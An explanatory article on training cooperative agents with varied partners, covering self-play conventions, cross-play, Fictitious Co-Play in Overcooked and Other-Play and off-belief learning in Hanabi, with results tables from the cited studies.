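# Why agents need varied partners and opponents in training

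## Why strangers are hard to play with, and how zero-sum games differ

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, to increase the expected total reward. How well a policy performs depends on the other agents. Developers often deal with this by self-play, in which an agent trains with or against copies of itself. The resulting policy can perform poorly with anyone else, even if it is excellent with those copies.

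The usual remedy is to train with many different partners or opponents. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe exposure to "sufficiently diverse behaviours during training" as a core challenge in building agents that can cooperate with newcomers, and they point to a similar need in zero-sum games. In practice, both needs are met in much the same way, by assembling a population of other policies to train with. But the reasons for them differ, as two very small games show.

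### Games and best responses

Du and colleagues sort multi-agent problems by how the players' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, note that these players have no conflicting interests and that their only difficulty is coordinating on an action that is good for all of them. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games fall between the two. For example, a couple would rather go to the cinema together than apart, but each prefers a different film.

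A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given partner, opponent or mixture of them. An agent could compute one if it knew how everyone else would play. Usually it doesn't, so game theorists use the Nash equilibrium instead, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Self-play is a search for such a set. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) define its objective in cooperative games as finding the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected return when π₁ plays with π₂. This objective is a problem for cooperation with strangers because it lets one training run choose both policies, and the run has no control over a stranger's policy.

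### The passing game

Two people walk towards each other on a path. Each chooses left or right, and both score 1 if they choose the same side (each keeping to their own left, say) and 0 otherwise. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe the same game with two drivers in a country without traffic rules.

Suppose an agent learns this game by self-play, starting from nearly random choices. If its copy happens to go left slightly more than half the time, going left scores slightly better on average than going right. Training then makes left more frequent, which increases its advantage. By the end of the run, both copies always go left and get a perfect score of 1. A second run with a different random start may end with both copies always going right and the same perfect score. The agent in each run has learned a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both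 sides follow it, but the training score doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary.

More self-play will not fix an agent's trouble playing with strangers. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains why zero-sum games differ. In a zero-sum game, each copy earns reward by finding the other's weaknesses, so self-play keeps exposing them. In a cooperative game, a partner's weakness lowers both players' reward, so they learn to avoid situations that expose it. For example, if a walker's copy is helpless on the right, the walker learns never to go there.

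The weakness shows up in cross-play, the pairing of agents from separate training runs. Take four runs, two of which settled on left and two on right:

| | Run A (left) | Run B (left) | Run C (right) | Run D (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run C (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run D (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard way to read such a table. The mean of the diagonal is the self-play score, the mean of all the other cells is the cross-play score, and a large gap between them means that the agents rely on conventions from their own training. Here the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 4/12, or one third. The cross-play score is below one half only because the runs split evenly between the two sides, so each run matches just one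 of the other three. If each run settles on a side by an independent coin toss, the expected cross-play score is one half. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reach the same figure with robots that learn to swerve left or right and then crash half the time with robots from other runs. A small table can exaggerate the problem, as it does here, or hide it. One time in eight, four such runs will all settle on the same side, and the cross-play score will be 1.

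Agents in a cross-play table often differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training, so they may not be a good substitute for agents written by different people. Wolski and colleagues checked this for Other-Play, an algorithm meant to keep agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. They varied details of the code to make 22 implementations, trained eight agents with each, and kept the 11 implementations whose agents played competently with themselves. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. Varying only the seed therefore gave nearly the same result as varying the implementation, at least for this algorithm in this game. The comparison doesn't show how well the agents would play with partners built on a different idea, or with people.

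### Two research programmes for unfamiliar partners

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, set the problem as a challenge to their field. Their example is a cycling accident in a foreign park. The bystanders all want to help, but they share no language and don't know who has a phone or who has trained in first aid. An agent in that position must cooperate, without prior arrangement, with teammates of any origin, and the name for this is ad hoc teamwork. (*The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which carries the problem over to language models that talk to each other in ordinary language, traces the idea back to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and credits Stone's group with the formal definition.)

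Stone and colleagues also specified a test for comparing two candidate agents. The tester starts with a pool of possible teammates and draws a team that can do some task to a minimum standard. The tester then removes one member at random, puts the first candidate in the empty place, and records the score, then does the same with the second candidate in the same place. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player for that kind of task and that pool. The designer has no control over the other teammates, which may be old software that nobody can alter any more. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes the field in similar terms, with one agent under the researchers' control and teammates that follow simple rules or frozen policies.

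Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination in 2020 as a problem for the designers of agents. Several firms build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic, but the firms cannot coordinate on what their cars learn. The problem is to find a learning algorithm that they should all agree to use. Each firm runs the algorithm separately, and the resulting agents must cooperate from their first game, without further training. In the strict sense of the term, the stranger is always an agent trained by another run of the same algorithm. Treutlein and colleagues proposed a tighter version in which the designers may share the high-level idea of an algorithm but no random seeds, parameters or code.

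Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can have different answers. Suppose the passing game has a third route, across the grass, which scores 0.9 if both walkers take it and 0 if only one does. An ad hoc agent that expects to meet self-play walkers, half of them on the left and half on the right, should choose one of those sides and score 0.5 on average, because none of those walkers ever takes the grass. Two designers who can choose an algorithm together, but have no way to single out left from right, should choose one that takes the grass, and their agents score 0.9. Treutlein and colleagues make this point with a game of levers: a best response to badly chosen teammates is limited by what those teammates do, while zero-shot coordination can improve both sides at once. However, zero-shot coordination assumes that the other side has cooperated in the design, which a human pedestrian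 has not done. The term has since been used more loosely. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) opens with a broad definition, the ability to adapt to any new partner in a cooperative task, and gives the strict one later.

### What a varied set of partners teaches

In a single round of the original passing game, an agent can only guess. Suppose instead that the two walkers meet ten times, and that the partner always keeps to the same side, with left and right equally likely. An agent that always keeps left scores either 10 or 0, for an average of 5. An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies the partner's last side averages 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, which is the highest average any strategy can achieve.

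Self-play cannot favour the copying rule, because an agent that starts left and then copies its partner scores 10 when paired with itself, and so does an agent that always keeps left. The partner never goes right, so how the agent would respond to that doesn't affect the reward. If half the agent's partners keep left and half keep right, copying scores 4.5 more points a game than always keeping left. Training with varied partners therefore rewards an agent for inferring its partner's convention from its behaviour and adapting to it.

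Varied partners, however, teach an agent only what their variety covers. Two copiers who start on opposite sides will swap sides every round and never match, so if both guess at random in the first round, they average 5 out of 10. An agent that had trained with both kinds of partner, in equal numbers, could use a longer rule: switch after the first miss, and if the second round also misses, stay put and let the partner switch. This rule averages 9.5 with the partner who never moves and 9 with the copier, but only 5 with another agent that follows the same rule. Stone and colleagues anticipated something like this. They wrote that an agent should learn a teammate's strategy and play the best response if that strategy is fixed, but that even simple games become intricate once the teammate adapts as well.

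No policy can do well with every partner. A well-matched pair scores 10 in this game, but any policy paired with a partner who tosses a coin every round has an expected score of 5. So 5 is the highest expected score that a policy can guarantee whoever its partner is.

### Matching pennies

The zero-sum counterpart is matching pennies. Two players each show a coin. If the faces match, player 1 wins a point from player 2, and if they differ, player 2 wins a point from player 1. A predictable player loses, because an opponent who knows which face is coming can choose the winning reply. But a player who shows heads and tails with equal probability expects ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy in advance. The 50/50 strategy therefore guarantees the value of the game, which is the expected result of equilibrium play.

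John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a strategy exists in every finite two-player zero-sum game. His result, the minimax theorem, is that the most player 1 can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. It follows that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when player 1's strategy secures the value for player 1 and player 2's secures it for player 2, as Nisarg Shah explains in lecture notes for the University of Toronto course CSC304. Two strangers can therefore play halves of different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. In the passing game, combining halves this way can pair a left-walker with a right-walker, which is not an equilibrium.

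All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff, as the lecture notes for the University of Pennsylvania's *NETS 412* state. Writers on self-play often overstate this. Jha and colleagues, for example, attribute its success in zero-sum games to there being "only a single mixed strategy equilibrium". That is true of matching pennies, but other zero-sum games have many equilibria. Suppose each player in matching pennies could also decline the round, which would score 0 for both regardless of what the other did. Tossing a coin would still be an equilibrium strategy, but so would always declining, or any mix of the two. Separate training runs might settle on quite different strategies, but any of them could play any other and the expected score would still be 0. The notes add that the equal-payoff rule fails in general-sum games. In the passing game, two players who always walk left score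 1, while two who toss a coin are also in equilibrium but score 0.5.

The guarantee requires exactly two players, because any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player whose payoff offsets the others' total, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe. It is also only a minimum, and may be far below the best available result. Against someone who shows heads 80% of the time, the 50/50 strategy still earns player 1 nothing on average, while always showing heads earns 0.6 a round.

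A safe strategy may be hard to find. If a learner in the role of player 1 has drifted to playing heads 60% of the time, it loses 0.2 a round on average to an opponent who always shows tails. This loss is its exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent can gain compared with equilibrium play. If the only opponent in training never shows tails often enough, the learner has no reason to correct the drift. If each player keeps switching to the best reply to the other's latest choice, the pair cycles between heads and tails.

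So variety does a different job in each kind of game. In a common-payoff game with rival conventions, no fixed policy is safe with every stranger, where "safe" means sure of what good coordination would earn. The agent has to find out whom it is playing with, and varied partners give it practice. In a two-player zero-sum game a safe strategy exists, and varied opponents are a means of finding it. (Some common-payoff games do have a safe policy. If a robot can avoid every collision by slowing down, whatever the other robot does, it has no need to guess sides.)

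### Averaging over a population

The standard way to put variety into training is to fix a population of partner policies π₁, …, πₙ and train one agent to do well with them on average. If S(π, πᵢ) is the expected score when policy π plays with partner πᵢ, the objective is to maximise

J(π) = (1/n) × [S(π, π₁) + S(π, π₂) + … + S(π, πₙ)].

Jha and colleagues write the objective J as an expectation over partners drawn from the population, which allows some partners to appear more often than others. The policy that maximises J is the best response to the population as a whole.

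The number of partners is a poor measure of how varied they are. A hundred walkers who all keep left affect J just as one would, and the best response to them is to keep left. An agent can also score well on average and still fail completely with one partner. In the one-round game with nine left-walkers and one right-walker, always keeping left maximises J at 0.9 but scores 0 with the right-walker every time.

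In a zero-sum game, training against a fixed population can also produce a strategy that other opponents can exploit. If most of the opponents in matching pennies favour heads, player 1's best response is always to show heads, which an opponent outside the population can beat by showing tails. If the population is perfectly balanced, every strategy scores 0 against it, so J is the same for the safe 50/50 strategy as for the rest. Besides averaging over given opponents, methods for zero-sum games must therefore decide which opponents to add and how much weight to give each.

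"Population-based training" has two meanings. It originally meant a way of tuning neural networks in which many learners run in parallel, and the weaker ones periodically copy the parameters of the stronger ones, along with slightly altered settings such as the learning rate. The developer then keeps the best learner. In research on cooperation with strangers, the phrase now usually means training an agent with a population of partners instead of a single one. Fictitious Co-Play is population-based in this newer sense because it draws its partners from separate self-play runs at several stages of their training.

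## Overcooked and the agent trained with many partners

Two walkers in the passing game have only one thing to settle, but two cooks in a shared kitchen must settle many while they work, such as who fetches the ingredients, who serves and which way round the counter to walk. Overcooked is a 2016 video game about cooks in a shared kitchen, and a simplified version has become a common test of whether an agent can cooperate with a stranger. In the first results, agents trained by self-play did badly. Two years later, an agent trained with a large and deliberately mixed population did much better with people.

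### The kitchen and its five layouts

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks stand on a grid. At each time step, each cook moves one square, stands still or interacts with what is in front of them. To make and serve a soup, they put three onions into a pot, wait 20 steps for it to cook, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns a shared reward of 20, so this is a common-payoff game. A game lasts 400 steps, and the score is 20 times the number of soups served.

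The five kitchens, or layouts, pose different problems:

| Layout | The kitchen | What the cooks have to sort out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room | How to move without blocking each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one handier for filling the pots and the other for serving | Who does which job |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow ring | Whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
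| Forced Coordination | Two rooms, with ingredients and dishes in one, pots and serving counter in the other | How to supply each other, as neither can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A longer ring around a counter | Whether to carry onions all the way round or pass them across, which is faster |

In Coordination Ring, the passing game returns almost unchanged.

Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to fail in such kitchens both because of conventions and because unfamiliar partners make mistakes. In their zero-sum example, an agent that assumes a perfect opponent takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative example, an agent that assumes a perfect partner takes the branch worth 8, but if the partner blunders, both get 1, the worst possible result.

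### Self-play agents with human partners

Testing agents on people is slow and expensive, so Carroll and colleagues first made an artificial stand-in. They recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games on each layout, and applied behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each situation and then lets it act on its predictions. They trained one clone on each half of the recordings. They made one available as a training partner and used the other, the human proxy, only for tests.

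The clones sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that forced a random action after three steps in the same place. The clones also played much worse than an average person in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far lower with the proxy. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the proxy is a weak cook and limits what any partner can achieve with it. To measure how much, the researchers trained a reference agent directly with the proxy. The self-play agents scored well below this agent and struggled even to match the other clone, which only imitates people.

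An agent trained with the first clone did much better with the proxy than the self-play agents did. Agents partnered with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the cooking, so on four of the layouts the researchers began with self-play and phased the clone in. They did not need to do this in Forced Coordination, because an idle cook there gets no reward.

The pattern held with real people, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 Amazon Mechanical Turk users and paired each with one kind of agent on all five layouts. The clone-trained agent earned significantly more reward than the self-play agent (p = 0.01), scoring higher on three layouts and about the same on the other two. However, this analysis leaves out 41 games, including many in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find its weaknesses. When the researchers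 included the uncooperative games, the p-value rose to 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The games give an idea of what went wrong. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for its partner to deliver soup from the top pot while that person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually kept moving in one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. In Cramped Room, they carried soup out by one fixed route even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap between agents was smaller with people than with the proxy because people adapted to an agent's habits, which the proxy cannot learn.

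They took the results as a case for training agents with models of people. But they also considered that a clone acts more randomly than a finished self-play agent, so it takes its partner through a wider range of situations, which might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because an agent produced by population-based training, in the older, evolutionary sense, had also done badly despite practising with partners other than itself. That population contained only three agents, though, and they all learned together, so it is a weak test of variety.

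### How Fictitious Co-Play makes its partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, gave variety a stronger test. They worked at DeepMind, in a close copy of the same kitchens with tomatoes in place of onions, and their method used no recordings of people in training. They called it Fictitious Co-Play, after fictitious self-play, in which competitive agents train against earlier versions of themselves. It works as follows:

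1. Train 32 agents by self-play in separate runs that differ only in their random seed.
2. Save copies of each agent as it learns, and keep three: the untrained network from the start, the copy whose reward is closest to half the final figure, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze all 96 saved policies, so that they never learn again.
4. Train one new agent, drawing its partner at random from the 96 for each game.

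The new agent therefore learns a best response to the whole population. Its network includes a memory, so it can base its next move on what its partner has done so far, like the walker who copies the partner's last side.

Varying the seed produces partners with different conventions. Some runs should end with cooks who go clockwise round the ring and others with cooks who go anticlockwise. If the two directions are equally likely, the probability that all 32 runs end with the same one is about one in two billion.

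The saved stages provide partners with different levels of skill. A finished self-play agent is a fast cook who rarely makes mistakes. A half-trained one is slower and less reliable, and an untrained one acts at random. An agent that practises with all three has to learn when to rely on its partner and when to do the job itself. The less skilled partners need no extra training, since every finished agent passes through the earlier stages.

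Freezing the partners stops them from adapting to the new agent. Suppose the new agent tends to walk on the left and its partners can still learn. The right-walkers will score better if they switch to the left, so the new agent soon has no right-walkers to practise with. A frozen right-walker never switches, so the new agent can only score with it by noticing where it walks and going right as well.

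The same drift affects a population whose members all train with one another, an arrangement that Strouse and colleagues call population play. In a population of 32 walkers, 20 might go left and 12 right, with both players in each game drawn at random from the 32. A left-walker matches its partner with probability 20/32 and scores 0.625 on average, while a right-walker scores 0.375. Right-walkers therefore gain by switching, and each switch increases the gain for those who remain. Eventually all 32 follow the same convention. A rare strategy can succeed in a zero-sum game because opponents have no practice against it, but in a common-payoff game like this one it only lowers a player's score.

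### Which kind of variety mattered

Before testing with people, Strouse and colleagues compared Fictitious Co-Play with self-play, population play with 32 agents, and training with a behavioural clone. They paired every agent with three sets of held-out partners: a human-like clone, a mixed set of 60 self-play agents, and untrained, randomly initialised agents. Fictitious Co-Play scored highest with all three. With the human-like clone, it outscored even the agent that had trained with a model of the same kind.

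They then removed or added one source of variety at a time. In one variant, the new agent trained only with the 32 finished partners. In another, the partners also differed in architecture: some had a memory and some did not, and some had much wider networks than others. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a 540-step game, across all five layouts:

| Test partner | Full method | No earlier stages | Varied architecture added | Varied architecture, no earlier stages |
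|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like clone | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Random agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier stages, deliveries fell by more than half with the human-like clone and by almost 90% with random agents. Varying the architecture helped only when the earlier stages were missing, and it then made up part of the loss.

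Some of these drops are less surprising because the full method had practised with untrained agents, like the random partners, and two thirds of the varied self-play agents were also untrained or half-trained. The human-like clone is a fairer test because nothing like it was in the population, so the drop from 10.6 to 4.7 is the most informative result in the table.

Removing the earlier stages also cut the population from 96 partners to 32, so the loss might in principle have come from the smaller number. A separate experiment makes that unlikely. Strouse and colleagues ran the full method with different numbers of self-play runs and tested each resulting agent with the human-like clone:

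| Self-play runs | Saved partners | Soups delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 24 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 48 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 96 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 192 | 10.4 |
| 128 | 384 | 10.8 |

Training with twelve partners at three levels of skill produced a far better agent than training with 32 fully trained partners (8.4 against 4.7). Adding more training runs helped up to about 32 and made little difference after that. Strangers in the passing game differ only in their conventions, but in Overcooked their cooking skill seems to matter at least as much.

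### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person read the instructions, practised alone and then played 20 one-minute games, four on each layout, with the agents in random order. After every second game, the participant rated on a five-point scale which of the last two partners they preferred. Carroll and colleagues had given each person a single kind of agent, but this design let the same person compare several.

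Participants earned $4 plus 10 cents for every dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 dishes each, which is between three and four a game across all the agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes on average than teams with any of the other three main types (p < 0.001 in each case), and they did at least as well as the others on each layout. They also delivered significantly more than teams whose agent had trained without the earlier stages, so the benefit of those stages held with people as well as with artificial partners. As in the 2019 study, teams with the clone-trained agent did better than teams with the self-play agent.

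People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, clearly over the self-play agent (p < 0.001) but only just significantly over the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes preferred other agents. Teams with the clone-trained agent delivered about as many dishes as teams with the population-play agent, yet people liked the clone-trained agent better (p = 0.003).

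The researchers also looked for an explanation in the recorded games. The Fictitious Co-Play agent spent 35% of its time moving, more than any other agent on every layout except Forced Coordination, and they took this as a sign that it collided with people less. The human players seldom moved. The half-trained and untrained partners in the training population gave the agent practice with partners who mostly stand still, which an agent trained only with skilled cooks would lack. Movement is an indirect measure of coordination, but participants noticed something similar. One wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the person moved.

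Pot use allows a more direct comparison with the 2019 study. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time, 11 percentage points more than the other. For people the difference was 14 points. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, much like the self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues had seen waiting at the top pot.

These results suggest that an agent can learn to work well with people without human data in training, at least in this game. They are weaker evidence about whether human data is useful, because the clone-trained agent had a single clone as its partner, made from half of only five human games per layout, while the other agent had 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and cite earlier evidence that training with several clones makes an agent more robust than training with one.

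### Limits of hand-picked variety

The evidence comes from one game, and Strouse and colleagues chose the sources of variety by hand. They warn that this takes time and that the researchers' own biases can shape the resulting agent. They also expect that a more complex game might require an unrealistically large population. Each independent either-or convention doubles the number of combinations, so a game with five has 32 combinations and a game with ten has 1,024. In this study, the partners alone took 32 training runs of a billion steps each. An agent may not need to meet every combination, but 32 runs can show it only a small fraction of 1,024.

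Later methods have overtaken Fictitious Co-Play. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) introduced a method that rewards partners for differing from one another, and reported higher average scores with people on the same five layouts. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that Fictitious Co-Play fails on kitchens it has not trained in. The gap is widest in Overcooked V2, a harder successor to the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report that Fictitious Co-Play agents from separate runs average between 1 and 46 points together in Overcooked V2, depending on the layout. Policies that language models wrote as programs and refined using only self-play average between 120 and 218.

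*PopGen* (2026) paired agents with simple scripted cooks in a version of the game where a player has to start the pot. Over 50 games with a cook that only fills the pot, the Fictitious Co-Play agent fetched dishes but never started the pot, so the pair served no soup. The agent trained with *PopGen*'s method did better but still poorly, starting the pot 0.78 times and serving 0.72 soups per game. When the partner did the serving, the Fictitious Co-Play agent did little, even though someone still had to fetch onions. Training with partners from different seeds and stages evidently does not guarantee practice with a partner who leaves one task undone.

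Strouse and colleagues also point out that their method needs a fixed, known reward, and that it may produce poor partners if people have a different goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen that stocks both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions, and the mixed soup scores nothing. The agent's training partners had different conventions, but they had all learned to make the onion soup that the reward favoured. The paper proposes adding partners that prefer tomatoes even when this lowers their score.

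## Hanabi and the removal of arbitrary conventions

Fictitious Co-Play prepares an agent for a stranger's conventions by showing it many of them. Another approach changes the training so that agents don't have to make arbitrary choices, such as between left and right, on which they could differ. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, divide earlier work similarly, into methods that make self-play less dependent on a single convention and methods that vary the partners. Researchers have tested the removal of conventions mainly in the card game Hanabi, where the conventions concern what a message means.

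### Hints and what players read into them

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in every colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in another player's hand that has it. The team starts with eight hint tokens. It uses one for each hint and regains one by discarding a card or successfully playing a 5. The team has three lives and loses one whenever a player plays a card out of order. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25, but it is zero if the team loses all its lives.

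Because hints are scarce, players do better when they infer more from a hint than it literally states. Suppose a two-player game opens with a hint that exactly one of a player's cards is green, and the player sees no green cards in the partner's hand. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the card has a 3 in 10 chance of being playable, and playing it would be rash. If the two players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the player who receives the same hint knows the card is playable. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call the card's colour grounded information because it is true whatever the partner intended, whereas the inference that the card is playable depends on the convention.

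Self-play agents invent such conventions. In their 2020 work on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents that differed in random seed and network design. They used the Simplified Action Decoder, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

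### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a smaller game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so strangers who each pick one of them at random match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both pull the tenth, they get 0.9.

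Fully trained self-play agents never choose the odd lever, just as they never choose the grass route in the passing game, so practising with a population of them does not teach an agent to choose the odd lever. Hu and colleagues tried training a population of agents in Hanabi and got poor cross-play scores. They later called this unsurprising, because the approach would necessarily fail in the lever game.

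Other-Play modifies self-play by shuffling, in each game, the labels that make no difference to the rules. It aims to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries. A policy that always pulls lever 3 now has a partner whose "lever 3" could be any of the nine equivalent levers, so it averages 0.11. Shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same. A policy that pulls it scores 0.9, which makes it the best choice in every separate run.

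The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways. During training, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so one agent's blue hint may reach the other as red. A code in which blue means "play your first card" will therefore fail in four games out of five. The hint's literal content stays accurate, because the relabelling applies to both cards and hints.

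Hu and colleagues tested this with and without an extra training task, in which agents also predicted whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown:

| Training method | With itself | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone raised the cross-play score more than Other-Play alone did, so Other-Play is only partly responsible for the 22.07. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task helps because it encourages agents to act on grounded information.

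Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, and the designer has to know in advance which labels those are. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled. Treutlein and colleagues proved that the problem is general, because separate training runs may choose different policies when several incompatible ones tie for the best Other-Play score. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that it solves their formal version of zero-shot coordination. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that their formal version did not capture its aim.

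### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning needs no list of symmetries. At each step, the agent assumes that a fixed policy, π₀, chose all the earlier actions, and that everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from then on. If π₀ acts at random, the agent learns from a hint about a green card only that the card is green, and nothing about the partner's intentions. The agent can still plan for a competent partner who will use such facts well, so it learns to give informative hints.

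To train such an agent, Hu and colleagues first train a network to guess a player's hidden cards from the game's history, assuming that π₀ chose the actions. On each turn, the algorithm draws a possible hand from this guess, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply, and updates the policy using the simulated outcome instead of the real one. Suppose the partner has begun to hint blue whenever the player's first card is playable. In the real game, playing that card would earn a point, and training would reinforce the convention. In the simulated hands, the first card can be any card that the facts allow, so the convention earns no reward.

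A small game shows why the agent must treat the past and the future differently. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. They gain 10 points if he guesses right and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Self-play agents use the light as a code. When paired with agents from other runs, they score +10 about half the time and −10 the rest. An agent trained as the best response to a random partner ends the game for 1, because it expects Bob to guess randomly. The off-belief agent removes the barrier and scores 5 with every partner trained with the same method.

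Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed level of randomness in choosing actions, so separate runs should arrive at the same policy. The proof requires players to take turns. In the passing game and the lever game, both players act once and at the same time, so there are no earlier actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. A designer can have the players in such a game move in turn and hide the first player's move from the second, but the resulting policy may depend on who goes first.

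The method can also build on itself. Level 1 starts from a random π₀, level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀, and so on. A level 2 agent interprets hints as if they came from someone who shares useful facts, which brings back some inference in a controlled way. Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with a clone trained to imitate people's recorded games:

| Agent | With itself | With other runs | With the human clone |
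|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Grounded information alone is worth almost 21 points. When the level 1 agent plays a card, it knows both the card's colour and rank more than 60% of the time. Many of the other cards it plays are safe whatever their colour. The Other-Play agents do well with one another largely because they all come to use rank hints to signal which card to play, and they lose most of that advantage when paired with the clone.

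Off-belief learning depends heavily on the network that guesses the hidden cards. Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *Off-Team Learning* that this network has to guess in situations unlike those in its training data. The policy itself may have the same problem with an unfamiliar partner.

### People as partners

Both methods are most reliable when the partner was trained with the same method. People have their own conventions, which are not random. Players on the website hanab.live, for example, use the H-Group conventions, a large written collection of techniques that they learn in stages and combine.

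In the first test with people, in 2020, Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Games with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, and the team lost all its lives in 45% of them. Games with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points, and the team lost all its lives in 85%. These averages include points earned before the last life was lost. Under the official rule, which scores such games as zero, the averages could be no higher than 13.75 and 3.75. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so scoring well with similarly trained agents did not guarantee success with people.

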